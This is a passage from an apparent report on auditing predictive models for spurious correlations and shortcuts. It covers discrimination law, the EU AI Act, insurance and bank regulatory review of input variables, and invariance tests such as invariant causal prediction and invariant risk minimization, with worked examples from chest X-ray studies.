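No American court has to follow any of this. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that disparate-impact analysis does not currently include the question of why a model works. It adds that this question mattered little until employers could search large datasets for unexplained correlations.

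### Kim's version

*Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) similarly argues that an employer should have to prove that its model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful". An algorithm that searches for correlations with job performance will find some, so if "job related" means only "correlated with the job", every such model passes the test by definition.

Under the first part, the employer would have to show that data errors, unrepresentative samples or badly chosen variables had not distorted the correlation. Claimants could hardly show this themselves, because they would need to trace and check records from many sources, and the developer would probably refuse them access.

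The second part concerns what the correlation means. One study found that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one already on their computer. Choosing a browser might make people more dedicated, though Kim thinks this unlikely. An unobserved trait might lead people to do both, or the pattern might be a coincidence. Kim is even more suspicious of a reported correlation between intelligence and "liking" curly fries on Facebook. If nobody can tell what drives a model's scores, people cannot even debate whether the reasons are acceptable, so Kim would not let the employer rely on the statistics alone.

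Kim does not require proof of causation. An employer might satisfy the test by identifying the trait behind the browser choice, even though changing someone's browser would not keep them in the job. This test is closer to what an auditor could check than a literal causal rule would be.

Kim also argues that developers should keep data on race and sex where they already have it, because without it, it is difficult or impossible to tell whether a model is systematically biased. The table of four officers shows the bias only because it includes each officer's diet, which the model never received.

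### A good story is easy to invent

Asking for an explanation is a weak test because people are very good at producing explanations that would sound reasonable to a judge. Employees who change their browser might stay longer because they take the initiative and solve their own problems. If the study had found the reverse, an employer could have said just as plausibly that people who keep the default browser are content with what they are given, and so less likely to leave.

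Grimmelmann and Westreich partly answer this by asking for a "reasonable evidentiary foundation", and their music example refers to empirically validated evidence. But they also see that the causation could run the other way, with motivated officers choosing faster songs. The personnel files might look the same either way. To find out which explanation is right, the department might have to play music to randomly chosen recruits and not to others, then compare how much each group exercised. Few employers will do this for every factor in a model that uses thousands. An auditor should therefore ask what evidence the company had before it saw the correlation, and what result would have contradicted its explanation.

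Some models may also be impossible to explain, even for an employer that tries in good faith. Scherer and colleagues point out that deep learning transforms its inputs through so many layers that the final parameters cannot easily be expressed in terms of the original facts about a candidate. Grimmelmann and Westreich would reply that an employer who cannot explain its model can use a simpler one. That is a fair answer if the simpler model selects nearly as well, but otherwise the switch would make selection substantially worse.

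Scherer and colleagues would instead judge validity by whether the model covers the important functions of the job, as identified by a proper job analysis. They would also replace rigid significance tests with a test of reasonableness, because significance means little in very large datasets. Their approach would bar a model built around something trivial, but it might still allow the Zootopia model, which uses species to predict a sound measure of police work.

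Even a true explanation of a correlation may not settle whether a company should use it. Kim describes a company that found that employees who lived closer to work stayed in their jobs longer. The likely reason is that long commutes wear people out. But discrimination shaped where people live in many American cities, so a hiring model that used distance would probably disadvantage some racial groups.

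One way to organise that argument is to draw the causal paths from a protected characteristic to the decision, as Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) do in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*. In their example, a candidate's political beliefs influence both where they live and how much community service they do, and each affects whether they get the job. The employer might justify the path through community service if the work calls for it, but usually could not justify the path through the address. Experts in the field would have to draw the diagram and decide which paths are acceptable.

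This causal question differs from the one about the hospital marker. Discrimination law generally concerns whether race or sex led to the decision, while an auditor of shortcuts asks whether the feature has a sound link to the outcome the model predicts, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

### Europe's AI Act

The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems before any disparity has been found. These systems include many tools for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

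Article 10 requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. Providers must look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", so a provider that used cost as a proxy for medical need would have to put that choice on record.

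Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. A model whose accuracy drops sharply when a hospital changes its marker would be hard to call robust. Annex IV lists the technical documents a provider must keep, including the reasons for its main design choices, what the system optimises, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

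None of these provisions requires a provider to show that its features are causal, or even to explain every correlation. A provider could comply by testing thoroughly in the right settings and documenting its choices. The Act does still help an auditor, who can test whether the assumptions the provider wrote down are correct.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A draft European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is meant to supply technical detail. Following a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

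### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration comes closest to describing the hospital marker. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency warns that models can learn features that are specific to one scanner or clinical site and carry little information about the patient. It recommends testing on data independent of the development data and reporting performance for relevant subgroups.

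The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use other methods to show that a device is safe and effective. It also treats the problem as one of performance, so a manufacturer whose device worked well at new sites would not have to prove that the model had ignored the markers.

### Public bodies that never checked

Two court rulings require public bodies to investigate the tools they use. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the prison service's use of five psychological and actuarial tools to assess risks such as reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. Canadian law required the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty because it had known of the concerns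 for years and continued to use the tools without checking them. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the tools were biased.

*Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020) concerned live facial recognition in public places. British public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the Court of Appeal held that the police had not done enough to satisfy themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. The court made no finding that the software was biased.

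Neither ruling concerns causation, but a duty to investigate is much easier to audit than a duty to use only good features. An auditor can establish a breach by showing that the public body had reason to worry and never ran a test. The *Bridges* ruling also gives public bodies a reason to insist on access to evidence before they buy a tool.

### Audits that count outcomes

Legislators have mostly chosen simpler tests. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 American bills from 2022 to 2024, of which 44 expressly aimed to reduce AI bias. The bills most often addressed bias by regulating outputs, for example by requiring companies to test or audit a system's results.

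New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known example for hiring. Before using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often they score above the median, and divides each group's rate by the most-favoured group's rate. The law sets no pass mark. The Uniform Guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, though they allow exceptions in both directions.

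Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The tool selects 60 people from A and 40 from B for the warehouse job, then 40 from A and 60 from B for the finance job. Overall, it selects half of each group, so the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is 1.00. Within each job, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67.

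Dunham reports on a 2026 Stanford study that found roughly this pattern in 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. The study analyzed each position separately and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one job where the tool's selection rate for their group fell below the four-fifths threshold. This did not show up in averages across all the positions.

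Pooling can also create the appearance of bias. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in 1973, when 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants got in. Rates within individual departments were roughly equal, and the overall gap arose because men and women had applied to different departments. The auditor's choice of how to divide the data can therefore change whether an audit finds bias.

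Even a careful outcome audit does not show why a model selects particular applicants. A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would have a ratio close to 1.00, as would one that relied on browser choice if browser use were similar across groups. An outcome audit can find a disparity that justifies asking for an explanation, but a good result does not show that such an explanation exists.

| Text | What must be shown | Who bears the burden | Is causation required? |
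|---|---|---|---|
| OCC test (1997, withdrawn April 2026) | A statistical relation to loan performance and an understandable link to creditworthiness | The bank, for a variable with a disparate impact | No, but the link must make sense |
| Regulation B (since July 2026) | Statistical soundness if the system scores age; no proxies chosen in order to discriminate | The lender for soundness; whoever alleges discrimination for intent | No |
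| Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines | That the test is job related; a significant correlation can be enough | The employer, after claimants show a disparity | No |
| Grimmelmann and Westreich (proposal) | Why the model predicts performance | The employer, after claimants show a disparity | Largely, though not a full causal chain in every case |
| Kim (proposal) | That the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful | The employer, once the model has a biased effect | No, but correlation alone is not enough |
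| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 and Annex IV (from December 2027 for hiring and credit) | Suitable data, checks for bias, accuracy, robustness and documented assumptions | The provider | No |
| FDA draft guidance (2025, not binding) | Performance in the intended patients and settings | The manufacturer | No |
| *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) | Reasonable steps to check that the tools are accurate for the people assessed | The prison service | No |
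| *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020) | Reasonable steps to check for racial and sex bias | The police | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Published selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The employer, through an independent auditor | No |

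## How insurance and banking supervisors review input variables

Some officials already ask companies to justify individual features. US state insurance regulators review the variables (named features, such as a driver's age) that insurers use to set prices. EU bank supervisors review the variables that banks use to predict which borrowers will default. Neither requires proof of causation, and both rely heavily on the company's own documentation of its model.

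### How a US insurance review works

Each American state regulates its own insurance market. State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Regulators consider rates unfairly discriminatory if two customers with the same risk pay different prices for the same cover.

The states' chief insurance regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which helps them with the technical work. Its white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, adopted by its members in April 2021, lists questions a regulator might ask. A newer *Model Review Manual* describes how NAIC staff review a model for a state. NAIC (2025) released a draft of the manual in June 2025. A task force of state regulators adopted a revised version on November 4, unanimously with one abstention, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial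 and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025).

Most pricing models for car and home insurance are generalized linear models (GLMs). A GLM gives each variable its own weight, which insurers usually turn into a multiplier. A young driver with a safe car might pay a base rate of $500, times 1.20 for age and times 0.90 for the car, for a total of $540. A reviewer can ask how the insurer arrived at the 1.20.

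Under the June draft, a review has five steps.

1. The insurer files its rating plan (the full instructions for calculating a premium) with the state, along with documents about the model.
2. The state regulator checks a shared database to see whether NAIC or another state has already reviewed the model. If not, the regulator collects the documents on NAIC's checklist and requests a review.
3. NAIC staff study the documents and write a confidential report for regulators.
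4. The state sends its questions, known as objections, to the insurer. NAIC staff assess the answers, and the state can arrange a call with the insurer if important questions remain open.
5. The state decides whether the rates comply with its law.

NAIC staff do not write the objections, recommend for or against a model or variable, or check whether a variable correlates with race or has a disparate impact. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) describes their reports as working papers to help state regulators. Insurers do not see these reports, and Allstate complained in its comments on the draft that insurers are not told when a review is under way.

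The draft also limits reviews mainly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors operating in at least 10 states. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade body, objected that size is a poor measure of risk because large insurers can often afford better modelers. The objection is reasonable, although a large insurer's mistake affects more people.

### What reviewers ask about each variable

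NAIC's white paper ranks its questions by when a regulator needs the answers. Regulators need level 1 information to begin a review and level 2 information to continue reviewing all but the simplest models. They usually request level 3 only if they still have concerns, and level 4 only if those concerns are serious. An appendix sets separate levels for tree-based models, which combine the results of many decision trees.

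| What the reviewer asks for | Level for a GLM | Level for a tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of every variable | 1 | 1 |
| How the insurer chose the variables | 1 | 1 |
| Significance tests for each variable | 1 | Not listed |
| How much each variable contributes to the model | Not listed | 1 |
| How the insurer tested the model's stability over time | 2 | 2 |
| A rational explanation for each variable | 3 | 1 |
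| Correlations between the variables | 3 | 3 |
| Variables the insurer tried and then dropped | 4 | 4 |

Giving the dropped variables low priority is a weakness, because the strength of a p-value as evidence depends on how many variables the insurer tested. NAIC advises regulators to question any variable with a p-value above 0.05 in a significance test, the same cutoff used for hiring tests. But it also points out that a p-value of 0.001 means far less if the insurer tested 1,000 similar variables and kept the best one. If all 1,000 were useless and independent of each other, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.001 or lower.

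When an insurer explains how it chose its variables, it may disclose how many it tried. If it doesn't, the regulator could see an impressive p-value without knowing that the insurer had tried, say, 999 other variables. An auditor should ask for that number at the start, since providing it takes almost no effort if the insurer kept records.

NAIC suggests that an insurer should have to explain a strange variable, such as data on murder or theft used to predict wind damage. Regulators can also compare a variable's effect in the model with its effect on its own. For example, people with some characteristic might have 30% lower losses than average but pay 25% more under the model. This could be correct if the characteristic is more common among people who are safe for other reasons, but the insurer should be able to identify those reasons.

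### The rational explanation

The NAIC defines a rational explanation as a "plausible narrative" that connects a variable to real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses. An educated layperson should be able to understand it. The explanation should give the regulator some confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but it does not have to prove causation.

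Suppose a car insurer wants its model to use a driver's credit history and how often the driver brakes hard, as recorded by a phone app. Both predict claims in the insurer's data.

People who follow too closely or look at their phones brake hard more often and also crash more often. A regulator would probably accept this as a reason to use hard braking as an input variable, even though it is a proxy for attention and following distance, not a cause of the extra crashes. Hard braking usually prevents a crash, so a driver who stopped doing it without changing anything else would crash more often. The variable may also be a proxy for city traffic, so the insurer should check that it still predicts claims among people who drive on similar roads.

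Credit history could predict insurance claims for several reasons, and the insurer could file whichever sounds best. People who pay their bills late might also drive carelessly. They might be short of money and put off replacing worn tyres. Or they might crash no more often than anyone else, but claim for small dents that a richer driver would pay to fix.

The insurer could also test these explanations. If people with poor credit differed only in being more willing to file claims, their credit history would predict claims for damage to their own cars but not injury claims from other people, who decide for themselves whether to claim. An insurer has the records to check this, but the NAIC's definition doesn't require it to.

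### The dispute over causation

In an early draft of the white paper, regulators also asked modelers to "go beyond correlation and document their basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) objected to this passage in March 2020.

NAMIC argued that this was not the law. It said that courts judge a rating factor by how accurately it predicts, and have rejected a requirement to show a causal connection to losses. On this view, charging safer customers less is fair discrimination and helps keep insurers solvent. NAMIC also argued that regulators could not create a new legal standard through a white paper, and that legislatures should decide which accurate predictors to ban.

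The NAIC partly gave way. The final text of its white paper still says that an explanation should go beyond correlation, but adds that "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". It also says that the white paper cannot change the legal standard for approving rates. The topics it leaves out of scope include the importance of causality versus correlation, and guidance for regulators who want a causal or rational explanation. So a regulator can ask for a rational explanation but gets little help in judging whether it is good. If the insurer has none, the white paper suggests "greater scrutiny", which is much milder than Grimmelmann and Westreich's proposal that an employer should lose its defence.

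NAMIC is persuasive about who has the authority to change the law, but less so in claiming that accuracy makes further questions unnecessary, because the hospital-marker model was also accurate on pooled data. A regulator who asks why a variable works may learn whether it is likely to work next year, which also matters for solvency.

### The actuaries' position

Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12 guides American actuaries in classifying risks. In *Correlation vs. Causation*, Andrews, Heppen and colleagues (2022) told a task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners that actuaries following the standard should choose characteristics related to expected outcomes. Actuaries do not need to show that these characteristics cause those outcomes. The speakers were members of the American Academy of Actuaries but spoke for themselves.

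Andrews and colleagues say that insurers cannot establish causation because doing so would require a randomized experiment, and it would be unethical to assign drivers to slippery roads to see who crashes. In their example, a 17-year-old loses control of a car on a rainy night. Youth, darkness and rain all correlate with accidents, but a statistical model cannot show that any of them caused this one.

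This is too pessimistic. The same presentation cites asbestos as a direct cause of mesothelioma, a cancer. Researchers established that by combining evidence from many exposed groups with knowledge of how the fibres damage the body, without randomly exposing anyone. Insurers could do something similar for a few important variables, though probably not for hundreds.

Andrews and colleagues see the rational explanation as a bridge between correlation and proof of causation. They also suggest checking whether a correlation survives when other variables are added, whether it holds on new data and whether published research supports it. These checks would make an explanation much harder to invent. They say regulators and the industry still need to work out criteria for an acceptable explanation.

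They call a correlation spurious if it has no direct or indirect explanation. By that definition, the hospital marker would not be spurious if Hospital A served a district with an outbreak, so an auditor would still need to ask whether the explanation fits the model's purpose.

### A risk class called "vendor system down"

Regulators find spurious variables (here, variables irrelevant to the customer's risk). Many insurers buy customer data from outside vendors. When the vendor returns no data on a customer, some insurers put that customer in an "unknown" class with its own multiplier.

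At the meeting that adopted the manual, Pennsylvania's representative, Michael McKenney, described filings in which a customer was "unknown" because the vendor's system was down during the query. A misspelled name could have the same result. One insurer wanted to use a consumer score that its vendor could not supply for 45% of policies. Another proposed charging customers in an unknown territory a rate more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one. Pennsylvania had to raise the issue three times before the insurer removed that rate.

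Even a multiplier of 1.00 can raise a customer's premium. Suppose the average premium is $900, and the insurer introduces a score that gives half its customers a multiplier of 0.80. The other half have no score and get 1.00. To collect the same total premium, the insurer has to raise the base rate to $1,000. Customers with a score then pay $800 and those without one pay $1,000, although the insurer has learned nothing about the second group. McKenney recommended giving customers without a score the average multiplier, here 0.90, which would keep their premium at $900 if the base rate stayed at $1,000. The insurer would then collect less than before, so it would have to raise the base rate again and recalculate.

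These cases are easy to judge because the class has a name, so anyone who reads "vendor system down" in a list of risk characteristics can see the problem. Regulators still disagree about what to do. Pennsylvania wants common rules, such as a limit on the share of customers in an unknown class, while Missouri's representative thought the task force did not need to take further action.

### Models without simple multipliers

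A tree-based model may contain thousands of decision trees, each using a different combination of variables, so a reviewer cannot look up a single multiplier for age. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the National Association of Insurance Commissioners that listing every combination would not be feasible and that documenting all the trees might add no insight.

In its appendix on these models, NAIC therefore asks for a plot of how each variable relates to the prediction. One option is a partial dependence plot, for which the modeler sets a variable to the same value for every customer, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. This is an experiment on the model, so it gives some evidence of whether the model relies on the variable. But NAIC warns that the calculation treats the variables as independent. Setting everyone's age to 17, for example,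 creates records of 17-year-olds with 30 years of driving experience, and the model's predictions for them may mean little.

The insurer must also explain why each relationship makes sense. This explanation is level 1 information in the appendix, and the June 2025 draft checklists also made it essential for GLMs and penalized regression models (close relatives of GLMs).

The draft checklist for neural networks has no such requirement. Some of these networks judge a roof's condition from a photograph, which has no named variables to explain. The checklist instead calls for heat maps of the image areas that influenced the score, with the insurer's comments. The maps cover 10 images with the worst scores, 10 false alarms and 10 missed cases.

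The checklist also includes three questions that are more useful for finding shortcuts: in which seasons the photographs were taken, how often the people labelling them agreed, and whether anyone compared the predictions with an independent report such as a roof inspection. If most of the damaged roofs had been photographed in winter, a network could learn to associate bare trees with damage. A reviewer who knew the seasons would know to test for this, and summer inspections could show whether it had happened.

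### Bank capital rules

Banks have to hold capital to absorb losses on their loans. With a supervisor's permission, European banks can use their own models to help calculate how much they need. If a bank expects 1% of its loans to default but 2% do, it may have too little capital. Banks also have an incentive to favor variables that make their borrowers look safer, since lower estimated risk generally means a lower capital requirement.

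Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation covers the statistical models that sort borrowers or loans by risk. Their input variables must form a "reasonable and effective basis" for the predictions. The bank must also use data that represent its actual borrowers, regularly check the model's stability and results, and have people review what the model does. Under Article 179, estimates of risk must be "plausible and intuitive" and based on the main drivers of that risk.

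Suppose borrowers at one branch rarely default because the town's largest employer is doing well. The branch code is an effective predictor until the employer closes. A supervisor could ask why the bank considers the code a reasonable predictor, and whether data on the borrowers' jobs would measure the cause more directly. The articles give the supervisor grounds to ask, but do not require the bank to prove that any input causes default.

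Intuition can help reviewers find questions about a model, but it is unreliable for answering them. Reviewers relying on intuition would have questioned the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, but they could easily have approved the algorithm that predicted health care costs instead of health needs, because sicker people usually do cost more to treat.

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects banks to be able to explain these models and to show that better performance justifies the added complexity. A bank might justify the complexity by comparing its model with a simpler one. But if both were tested on data containing the same spurious correlation, the more complex model could score higher by exploiting that correlation better.

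In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk widely known as SR 11-7. It called for people independent of a model's developers to examine its design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with outcomes. It also recommended changing the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs moved by a sensible amount. In April 2026, the OCC revised its guidance and withdrew its credit-scoring test. The revised guidance is not enforceable, so an auditor can use it as a source of good practice but cannot treat every departure from it as a breach.

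### Little evidence on whether reviews work

Little public evidence exists on how often these reviews catch a bad variable. NAIC's reports are confidential, and one official chose Pennsylvania's examples, so those examples do not show how many similar variables other reviewers missed. Another regulator at the same meeting said some states were catching the problems while others lacked the staff.

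Regulators could test whether asking for a rational explanation screens out spurious variables by giving reviewers realistic filings that contain variables known to be useless, each with a convincing explanation, and counting how many they reject. They could also follow approved variables for several years and compare how well those with strong explanations and those with weak ones keep their predictive power. If those with strong explanations did no better, there would be little reason to treat a rational explanation as evidence of stability.

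AI may soon help regulators review filings. NAIC staff gave regulators a session on using it to review pricing GLMs, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Such tools could find missing documents and inconsistent figures across far more filings than a small team can read. But insurers can use AI to write a plausible explanation for any variable, so it becomes more important for reviewers to ask for data that could prove the explanation wrong.

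## Invariance tests across sites and populations

An invariance test checks whether a relation in the data, or a model's behaviour, stays the same across environments (sites, periods or populations). A relation produced by a stable mechanism, like the one between pneumonia and the shadow on the lungs, should hold across environments, while an accidental one often won't.

### Testing at a new hospital

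The simplest invariance test needs only the finished model and labelled cases from a new site. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. They trained one pneumonia model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on held-out X-rays.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
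|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with the pooled data would have reported 0.931, but a hospital in Indiana would have got 0.815. With its threshold set to detect 95% of pneumonia cases, the third model wrongly flagged 29% of the people without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% of those in Indiana.

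The model scored higher in Indiana, though, than at either training hospital taken alone, so it did not get worse when it moved. Recognising the hospital had greatly inflated the 0.931, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. The marker detector in the two-hospital example gained in the same way.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall, 5% of the patients in each dataset had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

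| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five models, the ones with the highest and lowest scores at the familiar hospitals swapped places in Indiana, so a buyer comparing only internal scores would have picked the model that did worst there. The order in Indiana is uncertain, because the data from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Even the 0.815 in the earlier table has a margin of error of 0.07 either way. Margins of error usually shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting this one to 0.02 would take roughly 480 cases. An auditor should know this before choosing a small hospital for the test.

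Covering up the markers would not have fixed the problem. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Both depend on the equipment and its settings, and a person would not recognize either as a marker.

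A single hospital can also contain several environments. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of scanner helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

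Invariance tests can also compare time periods. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022.

### When every positive case comes from one source

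Some early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the hospital problem. Developers had few X-rays of the new disease, so all their positive cases could come from one collection and all their negative cases from another. A model could then get every answer right by recognising the collection. Scoring each collection separately would have exposed the marker detector, but it is impossible here because a collection with only sick patients has no negative cases to compare them with.

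Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues trained models on data of this kind and tested them on held-out X-rays from the same source and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. The Allen School (2021), their computer science school at the University of Washington, reports that accuracy stayed high on the first test and fell by half on the second, but does not specify which measure of accuracy they used.

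The team then trained models on the second dataset, which seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because its images came from a single region. The performance of these models dropped by a similar amount on outside data. A reassuring account of where the data came from is therefore a poor substitute for testing on outside data.

DeGrave thought clinical use of the models was rare or nonexistent, but at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals. The team could not establish whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. Auditors can't test a model at the sites that matter if they don't know where it is used.

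### Equal scores, different behaviour

Passing a test at a new site is evidence about the model tested, but may be only weak evidence about the next model from the same developer. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models. Within each group, the models differed only in small, arbitrary ways, usually in the random seed (a number that fixes the chance choices made during training), and did almost equally well on ordinary held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues then tested the models under different conditions.

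Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models gave similarly reliable risk estimates for each of the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type, so a clinic could not have used the standard test results to choose between them.

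Another experiment used records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury. Hospitals usually measure kidney function in a routine morning blood test, and order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching. The timing of a test is therefore a clue to what staff already suspect, but the timing is likely to change whenever a hospital reorganises its shifts.

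D'Amour and colleagues moved the records to different times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. All 15 models had performed almost equally well before. Now they performed worse, and by different amounts. Two models with the same design and different seeds both changed their risk estimates, but one was far more sensitive than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or times. (The edit was not perfectly clean, since kidney function does vary a little over the day.)

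This situation is called underspecification. The training data and procedure leave many models equally acceptable on the ordinary test, so which one the developer gets depends on chance. The effect also occurs outside medicine. Across 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Models other than neural networks can be underspecified too. Among genetic risk scores built from different choices of closely correlated variants, performance in British people was only weakly related to performance in other people, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

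D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to others with the same design. A certificate should therefore name the exact version tested. If the developer retrains the model, even with the same code and data, the auditor has to test again.

Removing a shortcut sometimes makes a model less accurate, and developers are likely to use this to defend keeping it. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and the marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignores them can lose accuracy on similar photographs. But in a preliminary test on the kidney data, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. An auditor can ask the developer to retrain without the disputed feature and report the new score.

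### Invariant causal prediction

Two older methods search for stable relations before the model is finished. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced the first, invariant causal prediction, in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). It works on a table of named features and data from several environments.

1. Choose a subset of the features and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from them, using the data from all the sites.
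2. Compare the formula's errors at the different sites. If their distributions differ, discard the subset.
3. Do this for every possible subset, including the empty one.
4. Report only the features that appear in every subset that survived.

Vlontzos and colleagues describe a model that predicts hospital readmissions from the day of the week, because its training hospital concentrated severe cases at weekends. Suppose that 30% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones are readmitted at every hospital. At Hospital A, where the model was trained, 90% of weekend patients are severe, so the weekend readmission rate is 28%. Half of A's weekday patients are severe, so the weekday rate is 20%. Half of all patients at Hospital B are severe, so its overall rate is also 20%.

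A formula that uses only the weekend makes different errors at the two hospitals, so the method rejects it. The empty subset, which uses no features, also fails because hospital A has more readmissions overall. Severity alone passes, and so does severity together with the weekend, because the weekend adds nothing once severity is known. The method reports severity because it is the only feature in both passing subsets.

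This procedure is cautious and, like the algorithms that Nastl and Hardt tried, often reports nothing. If the two hospitals were too alike, even the empty subset would pass the test, so no feature could appear in every passing subset. If the records left out severity, no subset would pass. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets, and it is infeasible for pixels.

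More importantly for an audit, the method never examines the deployed model. An auditor with the data could run the method, but would need a separate experiment on the model to find which features it relies on before comparing them with the method's list.

### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2019) proposed a method for images and other inputs without named columns. One part of the model turns an input, such as an X-ray, into a set of measurements, and a second part turns the measurements into a prediction. Training searches for measurements for which the same second part is optimal at every site. A hospital marker should fail this condition because the best way to predict from it differs between hospitals.

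Checking the condition exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty. In the form that Fokoué gives, training minimises the sum over all sites *e* of

*R*ₑ(*h*) + *λ* × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × *h*) at *w* = 1)²

Here *R*ₑ(*h*) is the average error of model *h* at site *e*, *w* is a number that multiplies all the model's outputs, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If multiplying every output by 1.1 would reduce the error at one hospital, the slope of that hospital's error with respect to *w* is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero only if the model is correctly scaled for every hospital at once.

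Correct scaling is a weaker condition than using the right features, so a model can meet it while relying on a shortcut. Vlontzos and colleagues work out a simple case in which a spurious feature's average shifts by some amount at each site. They use a related penalty, which measures how much the slope varies between sites. The slope depends on the square of the shift, so it is the same at a site shifted by −1 as at a site shifted by +1. With three sites shifted by −1, +1 and +1, the penalty is zero and fails to detect the shortcut.

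Fokoué's claim that the method recovers causal features also assumes that the training sites are sufficiently diverse. If every hospital in the training data marked its sick patients in the same way, the best way to use the marker for prediction would be the same at every hospital, so the penalty would not discourage the model from using it. Even when the method works, the features it keeps are stable but not necessarily causal.

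That need not matter under the standard suggested earlier. But an auditor who learns that a developer used invariant risk minimization knows little more than that the developer tried to avoid spurious features. The finished model could still rely on a shortcut, so someone has to test it.

### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

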